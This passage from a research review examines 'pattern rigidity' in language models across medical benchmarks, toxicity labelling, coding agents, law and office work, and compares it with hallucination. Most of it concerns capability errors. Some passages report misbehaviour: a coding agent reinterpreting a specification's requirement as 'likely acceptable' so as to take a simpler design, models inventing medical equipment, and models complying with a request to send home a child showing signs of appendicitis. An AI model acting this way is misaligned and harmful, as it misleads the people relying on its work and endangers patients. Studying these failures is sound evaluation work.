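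The training data may matter more than any of these settings. In a small experiment with the chains of equations, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* applied GRPO to models first trained on either forward or backward solutions. Only the models trained on forward solutions lost range. Reinforcement learning may therefore amplify a problem that began when the models learned to copy solutions.

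### Causes and correlations

The clearest causal results come from experiments that changed the training and kept the task fixed. Leaving a pair of letter operations out of training made models fail on that pair. Unexplained choices in the training solutions reduced the range of problems that small models could solve, and removing those choices prevented the loss. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy but reduced the model's range as training continued.

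None of these experiments measured pattern rigidity as the four conditions define it. A lower pass@256 on ordinary problems means that some solutions have become harder to find. These may include the ones that altered versions need, but Yue and colleagues did not test any altered versions. The comparisons of models with thinking on and off use altered problems, but where both settings belong to the same model, they change how long it reasons and not how it was trained.

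There is only correlational evidence that the scarcity of River Crossing puzzles caused the early failures, or that DeepSeek's mixture of solutions made its models sensitive to an opening word. Researchers could test such claims directly by training copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect, such as how often a familiar puzzle appears with a changed condition. They would then compare the copies on altered puzzles and matched controls. If the copies did equally well on the controls but differed on the altered puzzles, the difference in training data would be the likely cause.

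## Clinical questions with an altered detail

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes two cases that differ in only one line of the patient's history. In both, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a racing heart, low blood oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the first case, he has had a collapsed lung before, so another is the likely explanation. In the second, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so a clot may have travelled to his lungs, which needs different treatment. A language model diagnosed a collapsed lung in both cases.

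Medicine is a good subject for testing pattern rigidity because doctors learn standard responses to standard presentations, and a single detail can reverse the right response. Ordinary exams mostly test the standard cases, so a high score doesn't show what a model does when a detail changes. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.84 per cent on MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has archived its MedQA ranking because almost all recent models score over 95 per cent.

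### Misleading cues

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions meant to provoke the Einstellung effect, and reported the results in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They called the test M-ARC in their preprint and mARC-QA in the journal version.

Some questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. Others seem to call for a diagnosis or treatment that the case doesn't yet justify, and 53 of the 100 questions offer the option of seeking more information. A third kind gives a measurement close to a treatment cutoff, with context that makes the usual cutoff inappropriate. In an invented example, a patient's haemoglobin is just below a common threshold for a blood transfusion, but the patient has chronic anaemia, has had the same level for years and feels well.

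Kim and colleagues' main example is a question about a patient who has no brain and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting. The patient was lethargic and had an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. GPT-4o answered incorrectly because it took the EEG as a sign of a possible bleed inside the skull. That answer is tempting because medical texts often describe patients who take an anticoagulant and then bleed into the brain. However, a patient without a brain can't be expected to have a normal EEG, so the recording was no evidence of bleeding. The question also left out how long the patient had been lethargic. The correct answer was to get more of the patient's history before considering treatment.

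Bleeding inside the skull can also come from the membranes around the brain, so Kim and colleagues go slightly too far in arguing that a bleed is logically impossible here. Their point about the EEG is still enough to show that GPT-4o's reasoning is wrong.

Another question involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended repeating the measurement, the usual response to a doubtful reading, and falsely claimed that specialised cuffs can take blood pressure on the forehead. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar claim. Both models kept to a familiar routine by inventing the equipment it required.

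The models dated from around the end of 2024. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 52 per cent, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50 and o1 with 48. Five physicians, who had two hours for the test, averaged 66 per cent. Several models did no better than guessing. Medalpaca and Meditron, both trained specifically for medicine, scored close to zero because their answers went off topic, so their results provide little evidence about rigidity.

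Kim and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and checking how often the answers agreed. They calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. A model that gives the same wrong answer all 15 times scores 1² = 1 on that question. If only nine answers agree on the wrong option, it scores 0.6² = 0.36. Even the best models were overconfident, and the smaller ones more so. However, the researchers had turned off random variation in the models' answers wherever they could, so some of the agreement may come from that setting.

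The physicians also made many mistakes. On 20 questions, at least three of the five were wrong. The five averaged 36 per cent on these questions and 73 per cent on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 per cent on the same 20, close to its average for the whole test, so the questions that misled the physicians were not especially hard for it. On the questions where it did better than they did, its explanations suggested that it had taken account of a stated constraint that most of them had missed.

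By January 2026 the strongest reasoning models had caught up with the physicians on this test. On the questions that physicians most often missed, the top five models answered 55 to 70 per cent correctly with high confidence. DeepSeek-R1 had been reliably right on 45 per cent of such questions. Kim and colleagues had put their questions online, so newer models may have seen them in training. The improvement comes from comparing stronger reasoning models with weaker ones, not from turning thinking on and off, so it doesn't contradict the finding that thinking lowered scores on ReasoningTrap.

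M-ARC was designed to meet three of the four conditions for pattern rigidity. Its questions suggest a familiar answer, and many of them include the fact that makes this answer wrong. But a total score doesn't show how many of the wrong answers were the familiar one. The questions that require more information also fit the conditions less well, because the prompt leaves out the fact that would settle them.

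The study also lacks a matched control. Kim and colleagues tried to rule out ignorance by including only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate. This makes it less likely that a model lacked the facts, but the model could still have been unable to combine them. A control for the EEG question might be to ask a model whether an abnormal signal from an unplugged sensor shows that a machine is broken. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that expert review does not prove that their questions measure the Einstellung effect.

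### Removing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", without changing the descriptions of the patients. In one question, the option they replaced was "Reassurance". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions. Six models then answered both versions of those 68, with instructions to reason step by step.

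| Model | Original, correct out of 68 | Altered, correct out of 68 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, had the smallest drops. The article's text lists the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o under the wrong models, but the counts in its table are consistent.

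Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the tasks are slightly different, since the original version asks for the best of several options and the altered one requires the model to reject all the others. Medical exams often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and when the best option is removed, the second best can look acceptable. People might lose marks for the same reason, but Bedi and colleagues did not test people.

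The study also had no control for the new format. Replacing a wrong option with "None of the other answers" in some questions, which would have left the original answer correct, could have tested whether the phrase itself was a distraction. Asking the questions without any options would have shown whether the models could come up with "reassurance" themselves.

The study is weak evidence of pattern rigidity. The usual clinical method still leads to reassurance, which is no longer among the answer options. The exam technique of choosing the best-fitting option fails instead, and the model could read the changed list. Good scores on the original questions suggest that the models knew the medicine, but memorised answers would produce the same scores. The study also had no matched control.

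A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026), includes a partial control. The researchers removed the correct option from half of 500 MedQA questions and half of 490 AfriMed-QA questions, then told five models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. When the correct option was missing, the models still chose an answer about 70 per cent of the time on both sets. On MedQA, the rate ranged from 55 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

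The models stayed accurate on the intact questions, so the option to abstain did not in itself confuse them. A prompt that encouraged them to abstain when uncertain lowered the rate of wrong choices to about 48 per cent. Grok 3's rate fell most, from 75 to 29 per cent on MedQA, but it also became less accurate on the intact questions. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions. Much of the original problem was evidently a readiness to answer, which an instruction could change, rather than a fixation on a particular clinical method.

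The format can also change a model's answer without changing how the model processes the patient's details. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examined three models deciding how urgently patients needed care. While the models processed the case, their internal signals about medical content and urgency were similar across formats. The strongest signs of a format effect appeared close to the point where the model chose an answer. For one model, the result depended on which answer letter stood for which level of urgency. These triage questions had no option removed, but the results show why a lower score in a new format need not mean worse clinical reasoning.

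### Ethics cases without the conflict

Ethics cases can test for the same error without changing the format. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues altered well-known puzzles and dilemmas for *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, published in July 2025. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where some of them work, describes two of the alterations.

The first is a riddle from the 1970s. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered version states explicitly that the surgeon is the boy's father, yet some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

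In the second case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the doctor must decide whether to override them. Soffer and colleagues changed this so that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the refusal.

The consent case is an especially clear example of a template that no longer applies. The prompt states the consent, so there is no refusal to override, and the wrong recommendation comes directly from the familiar dilemma. The riddle has the same strengths. But Mount Sinai's account gives no scores, so "some" and "many" can't support an estimate of how common the error was among 2025 models. It also mentions no matched control for either case. A control for the transfusion case could ask whether to give a child an urgent treatment that both parents want, without mentioning religion or blood. Most models would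 probably get this right, but that would need to be tested.

### Paired cases

Chen and colleagues' case of the young man with chest pain comes from a set of 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. They started from an existing collection of artificial patient records and had a language model replace the details that distinguished one disease from another. Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1 per cent.

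The main measure, the "bias trap rate", is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model repeats the same diagnosis when the case is altered. GPT-5's rate was 51.9 per cent. Out of 1,000 pairs, it would diagnose about 543 original cases correctly. For the altered versions of those cases, it would repeat the original diagnosis in 282, give the correct one in 158 and give a different wrong one in 103. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 60.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 43.0 per cent.

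Success on the original case shows that a model can recognise a collapsed lung, but not that it can recognise a clot in the lungs. Testing that requires a matched control, which would describe a patient with the clot and nothing to suggest a collapsed lung.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the models had the necessary skill. A pair entered the test only if at least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Yet when these three models made the diagnoses themselves, they got both cases right in only 11 to 16 per cent of pairs. However, agreeing with a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding it.

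Some errors may also reflect real uncertainty. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the probabilities of the two leading diagnoses differed by less than half a percentage point. In their worked example, they treat the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung as the main cause. The earlier clot makes a clot in the lungs more likely, but a young smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs could still have a collapsed lung, and a doctor would want a scan.

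They also claim that stronger models are more prone to the error because they form stronger expectations. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-5 had a high bias trap rate, but it also got both cases right more often than any other model tested on its own.

In just over 35 per cent of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the deciding detail. In 43 per cent it mentioned the detail without analysing it enough, and in 22 per cent it explained the detail away. Chen and colleagues describe the last two figures as shares of the cases where the model acknowledged the detail, but all three add up to about 100, which suggests they are shares of all errors. The cases where GPT-5 explained the detail away fit the strict reading of pattern rigidity, while those where it never mentioned the detail fit only the broad reading. GPT-5 itself classified these errors, and human experts verified part of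 the classification.

Later tests address some weaknesses of this design. For *MamaBench* (2026), specialists in obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics wrote every case themselves and changed only the details needed to alter the diagnosis.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) uses pairs of cases in which one patient's details trigger a drug safety rule and the other's do not. A model that always gives the warning gets one case in each pair right but never both. On average, the 28 models tested got both cases right in 20.0 per cent of pairs. Models trained for medicine often named a plausible risk but applied it too widely or overlooked an exception. The researchers infer from this that missing knowledge is not the whole problem. That seems plausible, but a model that applies a rule too widely may have learned the rule wrongly.

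### Premature closure

In medicine, premature closure means committing to a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information, or accepting a diagnosis before verifying it. Handler and colleagues apply the term to language models that answer when they should ask for clarification, abstain, refer the patient for urgent care or refuse.

Pattern rigidity overlaps with premature closure, but it requires the deciding fact to be in the text already, whereas premature closure can also occur before anyone has looked for that fact.

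*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) has an example of each, from simulated cases of blood disease. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests, so it lacked the evidence that would have corrected it and missed an acute leukaemia. In another case, a patient with a weakened immune system had a dark brown skin lesion. The model described this colour as unusual for Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer with typically purplish lesions, and listed lymphoma of the skin as a possibility, but still settled on Kaposi sarcoma. An evaluator labelled both errors premature closure, but only the second resembles pattern rigidity on the strict reading. Nobody tested whether the model would have diagnosed the lymphoma in that case without the features that suggested Kaposi sarcoma.

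Handler and colleagues also gave their five models 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. When a question lacked necessary context but contained no signs of danger, the models answered too readily 73 to 96 per cent of the time. When an urgent case lacked context, the rate was 5 to 36 per cent. The models evidently responded to danger signs much more reliably than to missing context.

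Readers could dispute how serious the low-risk errors were. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors without other context. Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care last. This answer scored 0.08, where 1 means meeting every criterion. When the prompt stressed safety, Grok 3 kept the list of causes short and put seeing a doctor first, and that answer scored 0.75. Some patients might prefer the first answer. Language models also did the scoring, although separate judges mostly agreed.

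Some of the worst answers came from following a dangerous instruction rather than from pattern rigidity. In one case, the user described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis, then asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, sometimes naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same answer. Appendicitis was the familiar diagnosis, and sticking to it would have been right.

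### Examination questions and real patients

An exam writer chooses which facts the reader sees. In the chest pain case, the patient's history includes the old clot as one line among many. In a clinic, the patient may not mention it unless asked, and the record may be incomplete or wrong. A model that handles every altered exam question correctly could still fail to ask about the clot. However, a doctor can order a scan or see the patient again the next day, so a wrong first diagnosis doesn't always lead to wrong treatment.

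A hospital also can't use error rates on altered questions to estimate how many patients a model would misdiagnose, because the writers choose cases to cause mistakes. Kim and colleagues concede that their cases are unlikely to occur in practice. A model can do badly on such questions and still do well on average. Handler and colleagues cite recent evaluations in which advanced models outperformed clinicians on several diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases.

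A reasoning model's advantage on teaching material may not carry over to the clinic either. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared models on radiology cases from teaching collections and from real practice. With the key images included, the reasoning model o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases, against 0.81 for GPT-4o. On the real cases, o3 scored 0.79 and GPT-4o scored 0.77. A reasoning version of Gemini led the ordinary version by 0.11 on the teaching cases but trailed it by 0.03 on the real ones. None of these cases had altered details, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to pattern rigidity.

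## Content moderation, software, law and office work

In a clinical case, the changed condition is usually a fact about the patient. In other kinds of work, it is often a rule that somebody has chosen, such as a platform's definition of abuse, a software specification or a client's instruction. A model may have learned a different rule for the same kind of task. It can't work out from general knowledge which one applies, so it has to take the rule from the text it is given.

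### Labelling toxic content

The best-measured case comes from content moderation. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label posts from five collections, including tweets, game chat and comments on Fox News articles. Each collection has its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their plain-language account of the study, gives the example of a player who writes "you are awful at this". A games company might call this toxic because it insults another player, but it isn't hate speech under a rule that requires an attack on an identity group. If the prompt contains that rule and a model still labels the message as hate speech, the model may be applying its own definition.

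Each model first labelled 1,000 posts from each collection knowing only the name of the label, such as "toxic", and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. It then labelled the same posts with longer prompts, which added a definition, four labelled examples or both. The main measure is the rescue rate:

rescue rate = first errors that a longer prompt corrects ÷ all first errors

Overall, the models corrected 34.8 per cent of the first errors. Mistral-Small-24B corrected the most, at 44.2 per cent, and Qwen-2.5-72B the fewest, at 27.8 per cent.

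The models made their first errors without any definition, so only errors that persist after the models are given one can count as pattern rigidity. The reported rate also seems to pool the helpful prompts with five that contained a definition from the wrong collection, and a wrong definition is unlikely to correct many errors.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the effect of the right definition alone. Accuracy was 80.3 per cent without it and 82.0 per cent with it, and adding it changed 11.3 per cent of the labels. There are only two labels, so every change either corrects an error or creates one. In 1,000 posts, a typical model would make 197 errors without the definition. Adding it would correct about 65 of these, or about a third, which is close to the pooled rate, but would also create about 48 new errors.

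Casanova and colleagues use the term "decision stickiness" for the tendency of confident errors to resist correction. Longer prompts corrected 51.8 per cent of errors when the model's confidence had been between 60 and 70, but only 20.8 per cent when it had been above 90. The model didn't see its first answer in this experiment, so it probably reached the same answer again for the same reasons, rather than keeping to an earlier decision as the term suggests.

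In a smaller experiment, six of the models did see their earlier answers. They received examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. After all three steps, they corrected 18.7 per cent of their errors and 8.5 per cent of the confident ones. The correction rate was lower than in the larger experiment, which may mean that seeing an earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it, although the prompts and the sample of errors also differed.

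### Swapping the definition

The models evidently used the definitions they were given rather than just their own idea of toxicity, because a wrong definition made a large difference to their labels. With a narrow definition of hate speech, they labelled too few posts, by about 12 percentage points, and with a broad definition of toxicity in games, they labelled too many, by about 13 points. On the Fox News comments, accuracy was 78.4 per cent with the hate speech definition from the Twitter collection and 61.6 per cent with the gaming one. The models' average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent throughout, so a platform can't rely on low confidence to detect that it has supplied the wrong definition.

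Labelling with one wrong definition, taken from the Fox News collection, averaged 82.6 per cent accuracy, slightly above the 82.0 per cent with the right definitions. Casanova and colleagues suggest that some wrong definitions fit a model's own concept better. But the 82.6 per cent average excludes the Fox News comments, for which that definition is the right one. Those comments were among the harder ones to label, so excluding them biases the comparison in favour of the wrong definition.

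There is better evidence that a model's own concept of toxicity matters. The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each collection's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a definition tended to label that collection more accurately. After allowing for differences between collections, the correlation was 0.41, which accounts for about 17 per cent of the remaining variation in accuracy. Better memory of the posts, measured in three ways, was not associated with higher accuracy.

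A plausible explanation is that a model learns a general concept of toxicity from the moderation policies, examples and public arguments in its training text, and that a definition in the prompt shifts this concept without fully replacing it. The correlation doesn't establish this, because the analysis controlled for the collection but not for the model's general ability, and a more capable model may be better at both explaining toxicity and labelling it.

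Some of the persistent errors may come from the labels rather than the model. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels may not follow the stated definition exactly. Some posts are a single word of game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", which nobody could label reliably without the rest of the conversation.

The study also has no matched control, such as the same definition with the word "toxic" replaced by an invented label like "category K". Newer models are worth testing too, since the nine in the study included no reasoning models and the best known were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

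### Coding agents and written rules

Software projects also have their own style rules. The developers of VS Code, a widely used code editor, ask contributors to write a short function as "event => ..." without brackets around "event". A model may write "(event) => ..." because that form is common in other projects. The code works either way, but the version with brackets breaks the rule. *ContextCov* (2026) gives this example but doesn't measure how often it happens.

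Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured how easily a rule overrides a habit. Four coding agents, running recent Claude and GPT models, added a feature to a small web application. Each assignment left open a choice between two working designs, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. With no similar code to copy, all four agents preferred the same design for each of the six choices tested. When all the existing code used the other design, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt told them to follow existing conventions, so this is partly a test of obedience, but it also shows that their own preferences were weak.

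The researchers then wrote a rule that contradicted all the existing code and stated that it took precedence. Two agents, tested on two of the choices, produced working code that followed the rule in 59 of 60 trials. They succeeded in 38 of 60 when the prompt showed an example of the new design without saying that it had priority, and in none when the prompt gave no guidance. In four open-source projects, adding a written rule raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

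Agents may follow written rules too readily. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) used 40 small projects in which an instruction file asked for one convention and the code consistently used another. As the title indicates, agents can follow an outdated file instead of the convention in the code.

These results are good evidence that current agents will drop a familiar design when a short instruction requires it. They are less informative about long specifications, where a requirement may conflict with an agent's habit with no mention of the conflict or of which has priority.

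### Reinterpreting a specification

Wang and Zhang (2026) studied longer tasks in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*. They use "specification satisficing" to describe an agent considering a design that meets a requirement, then committing to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable.

Their main example involves cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. Suppose a record has three fields, and the first converts correctly but the other two fail. The specification calls for a function that takes new data and fixes the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", so the first field must stay as it is. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash went through these steps:

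1. It considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is what the specification requires.
2. It noticed that a failed field would lose its original error message if the new data didn't include that field. The specification doesn't ask for the message to survive, but the agent wanted to keep it.
3. It decided to merge all the new data with all the old, which could overwrite the field that had converted correctly.
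4. It described this design as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and reinterpreted the requirement to fit.

The resulting code failed two of 69 tests. When the researchers made the agent report the choice and check it against the specification, the agent wrote code that passed all 69, so it had the necessary skill.

The step from "preserving" to "likely acceptable" closely resembles the step from "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile" in the rabbit puzzle. The agent registered the condition and overrode it, as the strict reading requires, but nothing shows that it was following a familiar solution template. It called merging the "simplest implementation". Programs often merge old and new data, but nobody tested whether that familiarity led the agent to choose merging, and convenience would explain the choice equally well.

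For 113 tasks, Wang and Zhang also asked agents to report such choices before writing any code. The table shows how many reports they counted.

| Agent's reason | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |
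| Total | 90 | 227 |

The reports came from 61 tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 105 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They are not a count of errors, because the request encourages agents to find something to report and the totals include cases in which the agent hadn't yet decided. Two AI systems classified the reports, and one researcher checked only the cases where the two disagreed. The reports also did not distinguish the tasks that agents usually fail. Without any intervention, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 47.1 per cent of the tasks that later produced a report and 40.9 per cent of the others.

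Over four runs, the method raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 44.3 to 50.2 per cent. The request for reports was presented as coming from the people who maintain the task description and might revise it, so the agent could mention a choice without admitting a mistake. In a single run where the agent was asked only to look for mistakes in its plan, the rate was 44.2 per cent, about the same as with no check. Wang and Zhang argue that an agent that has already accepted a reinterpretation will accept it again on review. One run is not much evidence, though, since the rate typically varied by about three points between runs.

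None of these experiments covers an agent that "repairs" behaviour the specification requires. In an invented example, a shop's specification says that prices are always rounded up to the next pound. An agent asked to add a discount also changes the rounding to the nearest pound, because rounding up looks like a bug. A matched control could give the agent the same rounding rule in a program unrelated to prices.

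### Altered laws and altered facts

A model trained on many texts about a real statute might apply it even when the prompt contains a different one. Suppose the real law gives an injured customer three years to sue, and the prompt supplies an invented law that allows two. If the model's answer allows a customer to sue after 30 months, the model may be applying the real law. As a control, a test could put the same two-year deadline in the rules of a sports club. It is unclear whether anyone has recently run such a test.

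*PROSE* (2026) concerns "guilty bias" in predicting court judgments. It changes the facts of a case while keeping the law the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash rewrites a criminal case so that the charge no longer holds, for instance by turning an attack into self-defence. The new facts must fit the original people and order of events. The text can't include phrases such as "not guilty", which would let a model find the answer without using the facts.

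A model that still finds the charge proved in such a case could be following the pattern of an ordinary conviction or could have a poor grasp of self-defence, and a control would be needed to tell which. The answers may also be open to dispute, because lawyers often disagree about what counts as self-defence and the same model both writes and reviews the cases. The design is promising, but there is no usable estimate yet of how often the error occurs in law.

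### Office work

Evaluations of office work cover far more realistic tasks but reveal less about the cause of each failure. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of them, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and explained their preference. An automated process then sorted the explanations into categories, with at most one category for each comparison the model lost.

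The main categories of failure were not following instructions, formatting errors and accuracy errors. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. An unsigned web note, *Model Failure Mode Distribution*, attributes 14 to 40 per cent of losses to instructions, 5 to 10 per cent to formatting and 5 to 7 per cent to accuracy. These shares are not safe to use, because if instructions accounted for at least 14 per cent of every model's losses and formatting for at most 10, GPT-5 could not have lost mainly because of formatting.

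Work that lost a comparison could still be usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 per cent of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23 per cent the new expert preferred the model's version.

"Did not follow instructions" describes the output a client received, which many different failures can produce. Responses from Gemini and Grok sometimes omitted a promised file, ignored reference data or used the wrong format. A missing file is not an example of pattern rigidity. Ignored data could be one if the model used a standard figure or method instead, but the model could equally have overlooked one attachment among many.

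The category may also miss cases. Suppose the instructions say that a client's financial year starts in April, but the model prepares a quarterly report as if it started in January. One expert might write that the model ignored the instructions, while another might write that the totals were wrong, which could put the same mistake under accuracy. To call it pattern rigidity, an evaluator would need to see that the totals match calendar quarters and that the model can add up the same figures correctly when the periods are called A, B, C and D. The number of rigid errors could therefore be higher or lower than the number of instruction failures.

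Two further experiments suggest that some of the failures came from unchecked output or missing information rather than pattern rigidity. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files carefully removed the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and cut serious formatting errors in slides from 86 to 64 per cent, so many of those errors came from not looking at the finished file. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers shortened the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length and left out details such as where to find the data.

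### What an evaluation would have to record

None of these studies reports how often pattern rigidity occurs in professional work. To calculate a rate, evaluators would first have to count the tasks in which a familiar method or document form conflicts with something in the material. For each one, they would need to record the conflicting detail, where it appeared, the familiar solution it rules out, and whether the model followed that solution anyway. They would also need to run each task and a matched control several times.

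The number of conflicts matters because the error rate among tasks with a conflict can be much higher than the rate among all tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ordinary tasks contain a conflict, the model follows the familiar solution in 15 of them, and controls show it had the skill to do 12 of those 15 correctly. Those 12 errors occur in 24 per cent of the tasks with a conflict but only 1.2 per cent of all tasks. Estimating the second figure requires a sample of ordinary work. The 220 GDPval tasks would be a reasonable start, because professionals based them on their own jobs and the prompts and reference files are public.

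## How pattern rigidity differs from hallucination

If a model writes that the first pair of rabbits is "temporarily infertile" when the prompt says "permanently infertile", an evaluator could reasonably call this a hallucination. Jang and colleagues call it reasoning rigidity and argue that it is a different kind of failure. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition of "hallucination", which varies among researchers.

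### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces one early use of the term "hallucination" to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document does not support. Suppose an article reports that a company's revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A claim in the summary that revenue beat expectations would be a hallucination because it contradicts the article. Adding the year the company was founded would also be a hallucination by this standard, even if the year is correct, because the article does not mention it.

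Once people began asking models questions without supplying any document, the word "hallucination" also came to cover falsehoods about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. They treat hallucinations as only one type of error. A spelling mistake, for example, is another.

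In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) think hallucination should be judged by consistency rather than truth. They call output that is inconsistent with the prompt an intrinsic hallucination, and output that is inconsistent with the training data an extrinsic one. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 this is false, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, a document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true of the world, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

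Comparing an answer with the model's training data separates an outdated answer from an invented one, but outsiders can rarely check what a commercial model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by basing some questions on Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models were trained on, and others on things that do not exist.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) give the broadest definition of hallucination discussed here, in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. They count any unqualified statement that an expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified as a hallucination, so a true statement can qualify if it lacks an adequate source. They also note that the field has not settled on a single definition.

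### Does understanding make the difference?

Jang and colleagues distinguish rigidity, in which a model overrides conditions it has understood, from hallucination, "where models fabricate factually incorrect content". The birthday example fits their description of hallucination, since DeepSeek-V3 apparently lacked a fact and made one up. The model that solved the rabbit puzzle had all the information it needed in the prompt.

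But the contrast depends on a narrow definition of hallucination. Changing "permanently" to "temporarily" contradicts the prompt, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination in Bang and colleagues' sense. Their Olympics example also closely resembles the rabbit puzzle, since the model gives a familiar answer instead of the one the text requires.

Bang and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination only by whether the output is consistent with the input, so changing "permanently infertile" counts as one even if the model understood the phrase. They attribute these hallucinations to a failure to understand the input, but this explains how they arise and is not part of the definition. A defender of Jang and colleagues could use that explanation to argue that a model that understood the phrase and then changed it has done something else, but would need evidence that the model understood. That evidence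 usually comes from the reasoning trace, and Basu and Chakraborty found that the written steps often had no effect on the answer.

Liu and colleagues' definition is the most precise of these, but the rabbit puzzle reveals a tension in it. They ask evaluators to specify a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which is the part of that world available to the model; and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by these standards.

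For the rabbit puzzle, the reference world is the puzzle itself. The model has access to all of it, and the prompt presumably takes priority over what usually happens to rabbits. The claim that the pair is temporarily infertile is then false, so the output is a hallucination. An evaluator who thinks the prompt contains a typo could choose a policy that lets common knowledge correct it, and might then accept the same claim.

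Yet Liu and colleagues also write that hallucination covers only incorrect beliefs about the reference world. When a model's beliefs are correct and it ignores the goal, they call the error a failure to follow instructions. A model that represented the pair as permanently infertile and still wrote "temporarily" would hallucinate by the formal definition but not by their explanation of it. An evaluator has to use the formal definition in practice, because it applies to claims in the output and nobody can read a model's beliefs directly.

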